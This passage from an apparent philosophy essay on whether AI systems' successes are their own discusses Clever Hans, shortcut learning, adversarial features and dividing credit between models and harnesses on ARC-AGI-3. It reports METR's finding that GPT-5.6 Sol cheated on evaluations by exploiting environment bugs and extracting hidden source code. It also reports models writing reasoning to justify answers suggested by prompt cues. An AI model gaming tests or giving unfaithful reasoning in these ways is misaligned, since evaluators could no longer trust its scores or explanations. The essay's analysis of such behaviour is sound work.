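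In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the ear of the horse, Hans, and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. Hans was right in 3 of 31 trials, and in 29 of 31 when the two men repeated the trials knowing the answers. With numerals on cards, he scored 98 per cent when the questioner knew the number and 8 per cent when nobody did.

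Hans also needed to see the questioner. When he wore large blinders, he was right 6 per cent of the time if the questioner was out of sight and 89 per cent if the questioner was in view. Pfungst eventually noticed that after asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little without realising it, and he stopped.

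Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4, Hans tapped 14 because Pfungst did not move until then. Hans also started tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note. The signal worked well at distances up to three and a half metres, but not at all beyond four and a half.

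Hans was very good at reading his questioners, though he could not do sums. People who watched Pfungst with the horse without knowing about the head movements never noticed them. Stopping at the right moment was Hans's own success, but getting the sum right was not, because the questioner had done the sum.

An environmental correlation links a cue to what a system is meant to track, and it may hold in some places and fail in others. Hans relied on a correlation between the questioner's head-jerk and the right answer, which held only when the questioner knew the answer. A shortcut is a learned rule that uses such a cue and fails where the correlation fails.

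*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) gives a test for shortcuts in models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. Suppose that during training there is always a red cloth on the table when the robot is told to pick up a cup, and a blue cloth when it is told to open a drawer. The test swaps the cloths. A robot that has learned a shortcut will then attempt the task that went with the cloth in training, instead of following the instruction. The shortcut rate is the share of test runs in which this happens. Pfungst ran the same kind of test on the horse Clever Hans when he asked for 13 taps but signalled 20.

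### Why training can favour a shortcut

Suppose a system has to tell cows from camels in photographs. Judging by the animal's shape gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time everywhere. Judging by the ground gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time in familiar places, where cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand. In unfamiliar places, farmers graze camels on grass and keep cows in dusty yards, so judging by the ground gives the right answer only 10 per cent of the time.

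If u is the share of unfamiliar cases, a system that relies on the ground has an overall accuracy of

0.95(1 − u) + 0.10u = 0.95 − 0.85u.

This equals 0.85 when u is 0.10/0.85, or about 12 per cent. Below that share, the ground gives higher overall accuracy than the shape. If 5 per cent of the photographs are unfamiliar, the ground is right in 90.75 per cent of cases. Training that rewards overall accuracy will then favour the ground, and a test on similar photographs will make this look like the right choice. A real system could combine the two cues, but this training would still lead it to give the ground more weight.

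A correlation in the training data does not always produce a shortcut, though. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents that could search the web or run code. Some of the factual training questions carried a tag that looked like a web-index label. When the tag appeared in maths problems, needless searches rose by 39.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and by 19.9 on a second set, DeepMath. The reverse experiment put tags that suggested code in maths training, and needless use of code on factual questions rose by at most 3.8 points. The agents had improved at factual questions during training but hardly at all at maths, so they may have learned the cue only where they were also learning the task that went with it.

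### Features that people cannot see

Networks can also use cues that, unlike the ground in a photograph, are invisible to people. An adversarial example is a picture changed so slightly that people don't notice, yet a network mislabels it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that this can happen because networks rely on patterns that do predict the right labels but are easy to disturb.

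They defined a feature as a function f that gives each picture x a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over all pictures. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where δ is any change from an allowed set and "inf" picks the change that does the most damage. Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90 per cent of pictures. Its average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it is useful. If a tiny allowed change can always make it disagree with the label, its worst-case average is −1, and it is not robustly useful.

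Ilyas and colleagues set out to show that networks can learn from such fragile features alone. They altered pictures until a trained network mislabelled them, then adopted the wrong labels, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the new network scored 63.3 per cent when the researchers had chosen the wrong labels at random, compared with 95.3 per cent for a normally trained network.

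In a second version, all the pictures in any given class got the same wrong label, so a network that learned from what people can see would do worse than chance on the ordinary pictures. The new network still scored 43.7 per cent on them, so it must have learned something about real cats from pictures that did not look like cats.

Whether these features are errors or real patterns is still disputed. In *Deep Learning*, Buckner describes a pessimistic view on which a network's apparent grasp of a category is a "Potemkin village" that looks sound only on ordinary data. He has since suggested that some of the features may instead be artefacts, which the network's processing creates when it interacts with the data. The Doppler effect is an artefact of this kind. It can make someone think that a passing train's horn has changed its note, but forecasters who understand the effect use it to measure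 how fast a storm is approaching.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are as useful as ordinary ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network. This distinction helps with questions of credit, because a network that gets a picture right through a real pattern has detected something, even if no person can see the pattern. Many birds see colours that people cannot, and nobody thinks this makes their recognition of a mate any less their own.

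### Shortcuts in recent models

In early 2026, people began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that even the right answer doesn't show how the model reached it. A model may answer "drive" because it takes into account that the car has to be there, or because it usually treats driving as the safe answer.

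To separate these explanations, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of questions. In each pair, a hidden constraint, such as the need to bring the car, determines the answer to the first question, and a small edit removes that constraint from the second. In one pair, the edit changes a couch to a lamp. The researchers recorded how often ten models chose the option that the constraint would require.

| | Constraint present | Constraint absent | Difference |
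|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

A model that always chose the cautious option would score 100 per cent in the first column, but its difference would be zero. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, but it sometimes acted on one that did not apply, so some of its correct answers in the first column may have come from caution rather than noticing the constraint. The large differences still show that the constraints affected what most of the models chose. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to select the questions.

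Li and colleagues also tested seven open models on distances to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way whether or not the task required the car. Requiring the car made driving more likely by a roughly constant amount but did not rule out walking. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly chose "drive" at short distances, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

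A second kind of test removes information that the task requires. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, used 175 multiple-choice medical questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 66.3 per cent with the images and 37.7 per cent without them, although guessing would give 20 per cent. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20 per cent, so the familiar set of options had apparently been helping it. With images, its score rose to 90.9 per cent. GPT-5 could therefore use the images, but its ordinary score included some successes that didn't depend on them.

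Models can also pick up on what a questioner seems to expect, as Hans did. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes how a model may adopt an answer because the prompt says that a famous professor favours it, whether or not the professor is right, and then write reasoning to support it. Hans could not make up a calculation to justify his answers, so his reliance on cues was easier to detect.

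### A test score as a cue

The people who judge a system rely on correlations too. Hans's audience took the right number of taps as a sign that he could do arithmetic. When a program passes hidden tests, an evaluator takes this as a sign that the model that wrote it has solved the task. The sign is misleading if the model has found another way to pass.

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that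 revealed the expected answer.

The estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating. When it counted cheating attempts as failures, which is its usual method, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out raised it to 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

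Extracting hidden source code takes skill, and the skill may well be the model's own, but it is not skill at the task METR set. If cheating counts as success, the score measures how well the model can get a pass by any means, and if it counts as failure, the score measures how often the model solves tasks in the intended way when it is free to cheat. Neither score measures how well the model would do if it could not cheat, since it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

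Even the lowest estimate applies to a limited range of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are cleaner than most real jobs.

### The case for the system

Every ability needs suitable conditions, as Sosa recognises when he includes the situation in a complete competence. Some of these conditions are correlations. For example, people judge whether a surface bulges or dips partly from its shading, which works because light usually comes from above. An upside-down photograph of a crater can therefore look like a hill. We still regard the ability to see depth as people's own, even though it depends partly on this correlation.

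Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer describe an ability that depends even more on its environment. In a 2002 paper, they report asking American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. Most of the Germans had heard of San Diego but not San Antonio. They seem to have used what Goldstein and Gigerenzer call the recognition heuristic, which is to assume that if you recognise only one of two things, it ranks higher on whatever you are judging. This works for cities because newspapers mention large ones more often.

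Knowing less can even be an advantage. Suppose there are 100 cities, and that choosing the only recognised city in a pair is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who recognises both cities uses what else she knows and is right 60 per cent of the time, and someone who recognises neither guesses. A person who recognises all 100 cities will then score 60 per cent. For a person who recognises 50, exactly one city is familiar in 2,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs, both are familiar in 1,225, and neither is in 1,225. Her score is

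(2,500 × 0.8 + 1,225 × 0.6 + 1,225 × 0.5) / 4,950,

or about 68 per cent.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer call such a rule ecologically rational because it succeeds by fitting the structure of its environment. The same rule would be useless for judging which city is further north. But a German student who uses it to judge population isn't simply lucky, because what she remembers depends, through newspaper coverage, on how large the cities are. The journalists deserve credit for their reporting, but she compares the two cities herself.

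In *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003), Jennifer McKitrick argues that exact duplicates can have different dispositions, contrary to what many philosophers assume. A key has the power to open a certain door, but it loses this power if someone changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same. If dispositions can depend on surroundings in this way, a system that would fail elsewhere may still have a competence here.

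McKitrick's argument answers the objection that a real ability must stay with its owner in every environment. It does not show that every power that depends on the environment is a competence, because that also depends on how the system and its surroundings came to fit each other. A locksmith can cut a key to fit a lock, or build a lock that opens for any piece of metal. In the second case the metal has little to do with the success, just as Temp had little to do with his room's temperature. Training is usually like cutting the key, since it changes the system to suit an environment that already exists.

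### The case for the setting

Jesper Kallestrup and Duncan Pritchard use their epistemic Twin Earth case to argue that ability is not all that matters for knowledge. They adapt Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet where a liquid looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. In their version, two women are exact duplicates and have had matching lives. Each looks at a glass of water and correctly believes that it is water. The first lives where everything that looks like water is water. The second lives in a region with plenty of the other liquid. She has never come across it, but she could easily have been looking at a glass of it now.

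Kallestrup and Pritchard hold that only the first woman knows that her glass contains water. Both women have the same abilities and use them in the same way, so the difference in knowledge must come from their surroundings. Like Barney's case, this is a problem for the view that knowledge is just success through ability. But it does not show that the second woman's success should be credited to her setting, because the argument works only if both women are right through ability to the same extent.

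The classifier that relies on the ground seems to have a weaker claim than either woman. When it correctly labels a cow because the cow is standing on grass, nothing about the animal has affected its answer, and it would have answered "cow" for a camel standing there too. The water in the glass, by contrast, looks the way it does because it is water, and San Diego is familiar partly because it is large. The classifier is competent at telling grass from sand, which usually gives the right answer about cows because cows need grass and farmers keep them on it.

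This difference does not settle every case, because Hans's cue did depend on the answer. If the sum had been 8 instead of 7, the questioner's head would have moved one tap later. But the cue depended on the answer because the questioner had worked it out. Hans is like Morris, who could take credit for finding out where the tower was but not for the passerby's knowledge of Chicago. Hans deserves even less credit, since Morris understood his question and the reply, while Hans only noticed when to stop.

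### Normal conditions

One test counts a success as the system's own if it comes from a disposition that succeeds in normal conditions. If "normal" means "usual", this test is too lenient. Hans usually succeeded because nearly everyone who questioned him knew the answer and stood where he could see them, so his answers would qualify as his own success at arithmetic. The classifier's successes at recognising cows would also qualify, as long as unfamiliar places were rare enough.

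We could rightly reply that conditions in which someone signals the answer are not normal for arithmetic, however often they occur. But this reply relies on an understanding of what arithmetic is for. People want the ability to add to be useful when nobody else knows the total. Sosa can accept this because, on his view, a community's interests decide which conditions count. The test then gives clear results only where people agree about the purpose of the task.

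Adversarial examples show that people can disagree about which conditions are normal for a network. The changes that fool a network would rarely occur by chance, so one that uses fragile features may be competent at sorting holiday photographs. A bank that uses the same network to check faces has to expect attacks, so altered pictures are part of its normal conditions. Ilyas and colleagues likewise say that people choose the notion of similarity that determines whether a feature counts as robust.

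### A wider range of environments

A different test is how many environments a system can succeed in. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, calls behaviour robust if small changes in conditions don't disturb it, including changes the system may never meet. For example, a squirrel behaves robustly if it keeps reaching a bird feeder from different places. Yetman thinks the best explanation of such behaviour is often that the animal internally represents where things are, and argues that some behaviour of language models calls for the same kind of explanation.

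But robustness is different from success. Yetman points out that a person who always holds a map the wrong way round will fail robustly. Range measures how broad a competence is, and even a narrow competence, such as the German students' use of the recognition heuristic, can be a system's own. In the cow and camel example, relying on the animal's shape works equally well everywhere but is less accurate in familiar places than relying on the ground.

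Adding environments can also fail to expose a shortcut. Hans performed for several questioners, both in his stall and in the courtyard. A hundred more questioners who knew the answers would have widened the range of his successes without revealing anything new. Pfungst needed a change that separated the signal from the answer. The swapped cloths and the paired questions about hidden constraints also separate the two. Such changes are more useful than a high score or a long list of environments because they show what a system is responding to, and therefore which task it is competent at.

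### Noticing when a cue fails

A third test is whether the system can tell that its cue has stopped working. Hans could partly do this, since he noticed when the cue was missing but not when it was false. When the blinders hid the questioner, Hans strained to see the man and tore at his lines if anyone tried to tie him. But when Pfungst gave the signal at the wrong number, Hans stopped there without any sign of doubt.

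When Gu and colleagues removed the images from their medical questions, most models answered anyway, which suggests that some models do not detect when a cue is missing. GPT-4o, an older model, often refused, which was the more sensible response but left it with a score of only 3.4 per cent, well below chance. The comparison is not quite fair to the other models, because the prompts told them to reply only with one of the options, so they may have detected that the image was missing and guessed anyway.

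*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading correlations in training text can make language models give wrong answers confidently and consistently, so methods that look for hesitation or changing answers miss the errors. Larger models have the same problem. People can sometimes discount a misleading cue. In a 2003 study by Daniel Oppenheimer, students often judged a nearby town they knew was small to be smaller than a city they had never heard of. They knew why they recognised the town, so they did not treat its familiarity as a sign of size.

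The classifier could learn to do something similar. Suppose it sees photographs in batches from one place, and that the shape and the ground mislead it independently. The two cues will disagree in about 18.5 per cent of familiar photographs and 78 per cent of unfamiliar ones. One disagreement is weak evidence that the place is unfamiliar, but three in a row are about 75 times as likely in an unfamiliar place as in a familiar one. If 5 per cent of places are unfamiliar, three disagreements in a row raise the probability that the place is unfamiliar to about 80 per cent. The classifier could work this out without being given the right answers.

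Training might still do little to teach the classifier when to switch from the ground to the shape. If 5 per cent of cases are unfamiliar, always switching at the right time would raise its accuracy from 90.75 to 94.5 per cent. If only 1 per cent are unfamiliar, the gain would be less than a percentage point. The rarer the failures are, the less detecting them improves accuracy, even if each one seriously harms the people who rely on the system.

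Requiring a system to detect every failure would be too strict. Barney cannot tell that there are fake barns down the road, and a skilled driver may not see ice before her car begins to slide. But detecting some failures can change what a system is competent at. If the classifier stops relying on the ground when it repeatedly conflicts with the shapes of the animals, the animals have begun to affect its answers. The case that it recognises cows is then much stronger, even if it still relies on the grass most of the time.

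## Can credit be divided between a system and its setting?

If a classifier recognises cows partly by the grass around them, some of its accuracy is due to the farmers who keep cows on grass. We can ask how much is due to them, just as parents ask how much of a pupil's exam result is due to her school. Whether the answer can be a percentage depends on how the causes work together.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, used the example of two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact, we cannot say how much each one contributed to a single event. He was criticizing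 claims about how far genes determine human traits. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, discuss the paper as part of his opposition to biological determinism.

In 1988, the philosopher Elliott Sober contrasted such cases with forces in Newtonian physics. If gravity and an electric field both pull a particle downwards, we can work out the acceleration each would produce alone, and the two add up to the actual acceleration.

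### Adding and interacting

Suppose two companies each replace an old AI model with a new one and also improve the setting it works in. The table gives invented success rates.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old setting | 20% | 20% |
| New model, old setting | 50% | 30% |
| Old model, new setting | 40% | 30% |
| New model, new setting | 70% | 90% |

At company A, the new model adds 30 points in either setting, and the new setting adds 20 points with either model. The total gain of 50 points therefore divides into 30 for the model and 20 for the setting, whichever the company changes first.

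At company B, either change alone adds 10 points, but whichever comes second adds 60. Its managers can truthfully report that the model added 60 points and the setting 10 if the company installs the model last, or the reverse if it installs the model first. We can't tell from either report how much of the total gain belongs to the model.

Even at company A, the figures are only rates, so the company can't tell from them which change made the difference to any given task. Suppose they come from 100 numbered tasks. The old model solves tasks 1 to 20 in the old setting and 1 to 40 in the new one, while the new model solves 1 to 50 in the old setting and 1 to 70 in the new one. These results match the table. Yet either change alone is enough for tasks 21 to 40, while tasks 51 to 70 require both. Because these two groups are the same size, the gains from each change alone still add up to the gain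 from both together.

*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) makes a related distinction in biology. It makes no sense to give genes or environment particular credit for one organism's trait, but one of them may be responsible for more of the variation in a population. Biologists often measure this with the analysis of variance, a statistical technique that divides variation among its sources. The philosopher Northcott extends Lewontin's criticism of the technique and argues that it measures causal strength poorly.

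Company A's figures illustrate one reason. Suppose many firms have the same choice of models and settings, and half use the new model and half, independently, use the new setting. The model then accounts for about 69 per cent of the variation in the firms' success rates. If 95 per cent of the firms adopt the new model, the model's share of the variation falls to about 30 per cent because fewer firms differ in which model they use. The new model still adds 30 points to the success rate of any firm that installs it.

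### Averaging over the orders

Game theorists have a standard way to divide a joint gain. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could arrive. Let v be the success rate, M the new model and S the new setting. The model's Shapley value is

½[v(M) − v(neither)] + ½[v(M and S) − v(S)].

At company B, the system's share is ½(30 − 20) + ½(90 − 30), or 35 points. The calculation for the setting is the same, so each gets half of the 70-point gain. At company A, the formula gives the 30 and 20 points we already had.

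Shapley values always add up to the total gain, and contributors with interchangeable roles always get equal amounts. This makes them a reasonable way to split a bonus between the team that trained the model and the team that built the setting. But each change at company B adds either 10 or 60 points, depending on whether the company has already made the other change, and never its Shapley value of 35.

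Very different situations can also produce the same Shapley values. Suppose either change alone had raised company B's rate from 20 to 55 per cent, and both together had raised it to 90, so that their effects simply added. Or suppose either change alone had raised the rate to 90 per cent, so that each could replace the other and making both added nothing more. The Shapley values are 35 and 35 in these cases too. A manager who has made one change and is deciding whether to pay for the other needs to know how much it would add, and she can't work that out from the Shapley values.

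The values also depend on the starting point. Suppose we compare the new model in its new setting with having no model and no setting. A model with no way to receive a task can't succeed, and neither can a harness without a model, so only the two together can have a success rate above zero. The Shapley value then gives the model half of whatever the pair achieves, however good the model is. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much one model adds compared with another than how much of a success is due to the model.

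### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize, an organisation that designs reasoning tests for AI, tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness.

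The harnesses differ in how they preserve the model's earlier work. The Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, but the model must select what to keep in its visible notes. Between requests, the Provider Adapter preserves Astra's private reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue from it. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

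ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because models from every provider face the same minimal interface. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its own developer designed. ARC Prize also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

Using the same interface for every model keeps the rules simple, but the interface may suit some models better than others. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI complained that the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. OpenAI had trained Sol to work with its past reasoning available. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports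 that the dispute centered on whether ARC Prize had used an older interface without features that Claude's interface offered.

To find out whether model and harness interact, we need scores for two models, each in both harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8 per cent, which many news reports compared with Astra's 99.9 per cent, came from the Standard harness. That gives us three of the four scores we need.

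| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | x |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the model first adds 54.9 points, and changing the harness then adds 37.2. Changing the harness first adds x − 7.8 points, where x is Sol's score with the new harness, and changing the model then adds 99.9 − x. Each contribution is the same in either order only if x is 45. The harness helps Astra more than it helps Sol if x is below 45, and helps Sol more if x is above 45.

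OpenAI tested Sol with retained reasoning and compaction, and its score rose from 13.3 per cent in the official harness to 38.3 per cent. But OpenAI ran these tests itself on the public games, whereas the scores in the table come from ARC Prize's semi-private set. If the settings multiplied Sol's semi-private score by the same factor, x would be about 22, and if they added the same number of points, x would be about 33. There is no good reason to prefer either assumption.

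ARC Prize's *Results* lists only one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model and does not name the harness. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, scores 72.44 per cent, but a reader cannot tell which of Astra's two scores, 62.7 or 99.9, to compare this with. We cannot estimate the interaction between model and harness without a second model tested in both harnesses on the same games.

ARC Prize varied Astra's reasoning effort in both harnesses. Increasing the effort from none to the maximum raised the score from 35.2 to 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, but only from 96.7 to 98.6 per cent in the Provider Adapter. Effort and harness therefore interact in their effect on the score, partly because a model that already scores 96.7 per cent has little room to improve. More effort did not always help in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low effort, less than with no effort.

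### What the points measure

The way ARC Prize calculates scores makes any division harder to interpret. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that when the test launched, the score for each level was

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. An AI that solves a level with twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 25 per cent.

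Suppose a model needs four times as many actions as the human, so it scores 6.25 per cent. A better model would halve the number of actions, and so would a better harness. Either change alone raises the score to 25 per cent, and both together raise it to 100 per cent. The first change adds 18.75 points and the second adds 75, much as at company B. But each change halves the number of actions, whether it comes first or second. Two causes can therefore seem to interact strongly in the scores even though each has a constant effect on the model's efficiency.

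A difference in performance between harnesses also does not show which feature of the harness is responsible. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's own examples for not clearly distinguishing effects from measurable factors. Finding that a crop grows better in one location than another does not show whether the soil or the rainfall is responsible. OpenAI's comparison likewise combines two settings, so Sol's 25-point gain does not show how much retained reasoning would achieve without compaction.

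### If the model tried

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin give an account of what a model can do that doesn't divide credit for its successes between the model and its setting. They adapt an old idea about human abilities, that a person is able to do whatever she would do if she tried. On their analysis, a model has a capability if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds at the task when it tries. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method of choosing among likely tokens, and the harness.

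Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to add if adding is the best explanation of its output. They do not assume that models have intentions. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24 and stay the same when she writes "plus" instead of the symbol. A model following an instruction to output 57 whatever the question would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so its correct answer to 23 + 34 was not an attempt at addition.

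An evaluator using this method discards outputs that were not attempts at the task, then checks how often the rest succeed. METR did something similar in the estimate that left out GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries only a narrow range of tasks. If it tries 10 of 100 tasks and solves 9, its 90 per cent success rate is weak evidence about the other 90 tasks, which may be harder.

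This analysis supports the claim that Astra itself can solve ARC-AGI-3 games, provided that its play was a genuine attempt to solve them. The Provider Adapter supplies conditions in which it reliably succeeds. Its lower score in the Standard harness does not show that it lacks this capability, just as a child's wrong answer to a confusing question does not show that the child cannot understand false beliefs. But Astra is less reliable at the more specific task of solving the games when the only record of its earlier work is the notes it chose to keep. Similarly, an archer who is excellent with a sight on her bow may be only fairly good without one.

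### Which conditions may we hold fixed?

The analysis requires only that suitable conditions exist, so it could be too generous if anything counted as a condition. A harness could include a calculator that works out every sum and puts the answer in the prompt for the model to copy. The model's answer would then change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording changes. The model would seem to pass the test for trying to add, even if it could not add 2 and 3 without the calculator.

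The evaluator can detect copying by making the calculator give a wrong answer. If the model repeats that answer, it was probably copying rather than adding. A good test of trying therefore has to vary the harness as well as the question, much as the tests for shortcuts separated a cue from the right answer.

A harness can also contain its designers' solution to a particular game. The Decoder reports that, with a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment but 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The first score is poor evidence that Opus could solve unfamiliar games, because people had built a strategy for the familiar one into the harness.

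The Provider Adapter seems different, because it preserves reasoning that the model produced. OpenAI's result with Sol supports this. Sol scored 38.3 per cent with retained reasoning and compaction, and it should have done far better if these features were enough to solve the games. We can therefore reasonably treat them as conditions that let Astra use its competence, like good light for an archer, and we don't need to know how many of its points to subtract for them.

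Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters and architecture, so they count the harness as a background condition. They regard this choice as largely a matter of convention. If evaluators keep a feature fixed in every test, it makes sense to treat it as part of the model. If engineers build a very complex harness, it may be better to say they have created a new model.

Whether to vary the harness or keep it fixed depends on what someone wants to do with the result. A company that builds its own harnesses should vary the harness when it compares models, because it wants to know what each model can do under the best conditions it could provide. A customer who can use Astra only through a finished product should keep the harness fixed, because she cannot change it. The capability that matters to her belongs to the model and harness together. Astra can still have a capability too,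 since the model may be able to solve the games given retained reasoning, while the product is able to solve them without the customer supplying anything else.

### Do we need numbers?

In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. ARC Prize reports that Astra built a separate set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then others for fighting and for predicting where patrols would go. ARC Prize accurately describes the scores in this harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools. But dividing the credit would mean assigning these programs to either the model or the setting. Astra wrote them, though they might seem to belong to the setting because they are outside the model's parameters. If we subtracted their contribution from Astra's, we would be penalising it for work it had done itself.

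We can say this without assigning percentages of credit to the system and its setting. The relevant facts are who wrote the programs, what the programs responded to, and whether Astra used them because they suited the game.

Some theories of credit, including Greco's early view that ability must be the most salient cause, seem to require comparing causes by size, though the comparison does not have to be numerical. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio's objection to dividing credit like a cake also applies here. Astra's success in the Provider Adapter can be fully its own even though it would have scored lower in the Standard harness, because depending on a condition does not mean sharing credit with it.

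Numbers are still useful for deciding what to change, because they can show the effect of the next change from the current position. If company B already has the new model, it should improve the setting, which will add 60 points. It does not need to know what share of its present 30 per cent belongs to the model. Likewise, a developer whose agents keep losing track of their plans can test whether retained reasoning helps and compare the gain with the cost.

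In Lewontin's example, one man mixes the mortar for a wall and another lays the bricks, and no measurement could show what fraction of the wall belongs to the man who mixed the mortar. If the wall later cracks, however, a surveyor can test the mortar and check how the bricks were laid. She may find that the mortar was too weak and that the bricklayer did nothing wrong, without dividing the wall between the two men.

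## Are the successes of AI systems achievements?

A success can be a system's own without being much of an achievement. A chess grandmaster who beats his nine-year-old child wins through his own skill, but nobody would congratulate him. Whether an AI system has achieved anything in this stronger sense depends on what an achievement requires besides competence. The philosopher Gwen Bradford gave an influential answer in *Achievement* (2015). Other philosophers have since applied her answer to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016.

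### A difficult process, competently carried out

Karlan (2023), in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, explains that for Bradford an achievement is a process that ends in a product, and that both parts matter. A climber and a helicopter passenger can reach the same summit, but only the climber has achieved something. Bradford also requires the process to be difficult and the agent to competently cause the product.

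Bradford holds that a task is difficult for someone if it demands enough intense effort from them, so the same task may be difficult for one person and easy for another. Adding 3 and 5 is no achievement for an adult, though it might be for a creature with a very different mind. Bradford also thinks effort makes an achievement more valuable, so if two novelists write equally good books, one despite great hardship and the other with ease, the first novelist's achievement is worth more.

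On Bradford's account, an agent causes something competently only if she has a significant number of justified true beliefs about what she is doing. Suppose a man mixes powders at random for ten years and stumbles on a medicine. He worked hard and his work produced the medicine, but he had no idea how it would, so he did not cause it competently. Sosa's archer instead needs a reliable skill, which she can have while believing very little about how it works.

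Bradford is also a perfectionist about value, meaning she thinks it is good in itself to develop and use certain central human capacities. She thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise the rational will, and that difficult ones exercise it more.

### AlphaGo's victory

In *Artificial achievements* (2023), Kieval argues that AlphaGo's victory has the essential features of an achievement as Bradford describes them. Machine-learning systems often succeed through new and insightful processes that even their designers cannot follow. Kieval concludes that these successes belong directly to the systems and calls them artificial achievements.

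The match fits this description well in some respects. AlphaGo learned from human games, played against itself, and then searched through possible continuations before each move, and this long process led to a product, the win. The most famous move of the match, the 37th of the second game, surprised the professional commentators. DeepMind said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000, so the program was not just repeating what it had seen strong players do.

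Whether the process was difficult, and whether AlphaGo caused the win competently in Bradford's sense, is much less clear. Karlan doubts both.

### Effort

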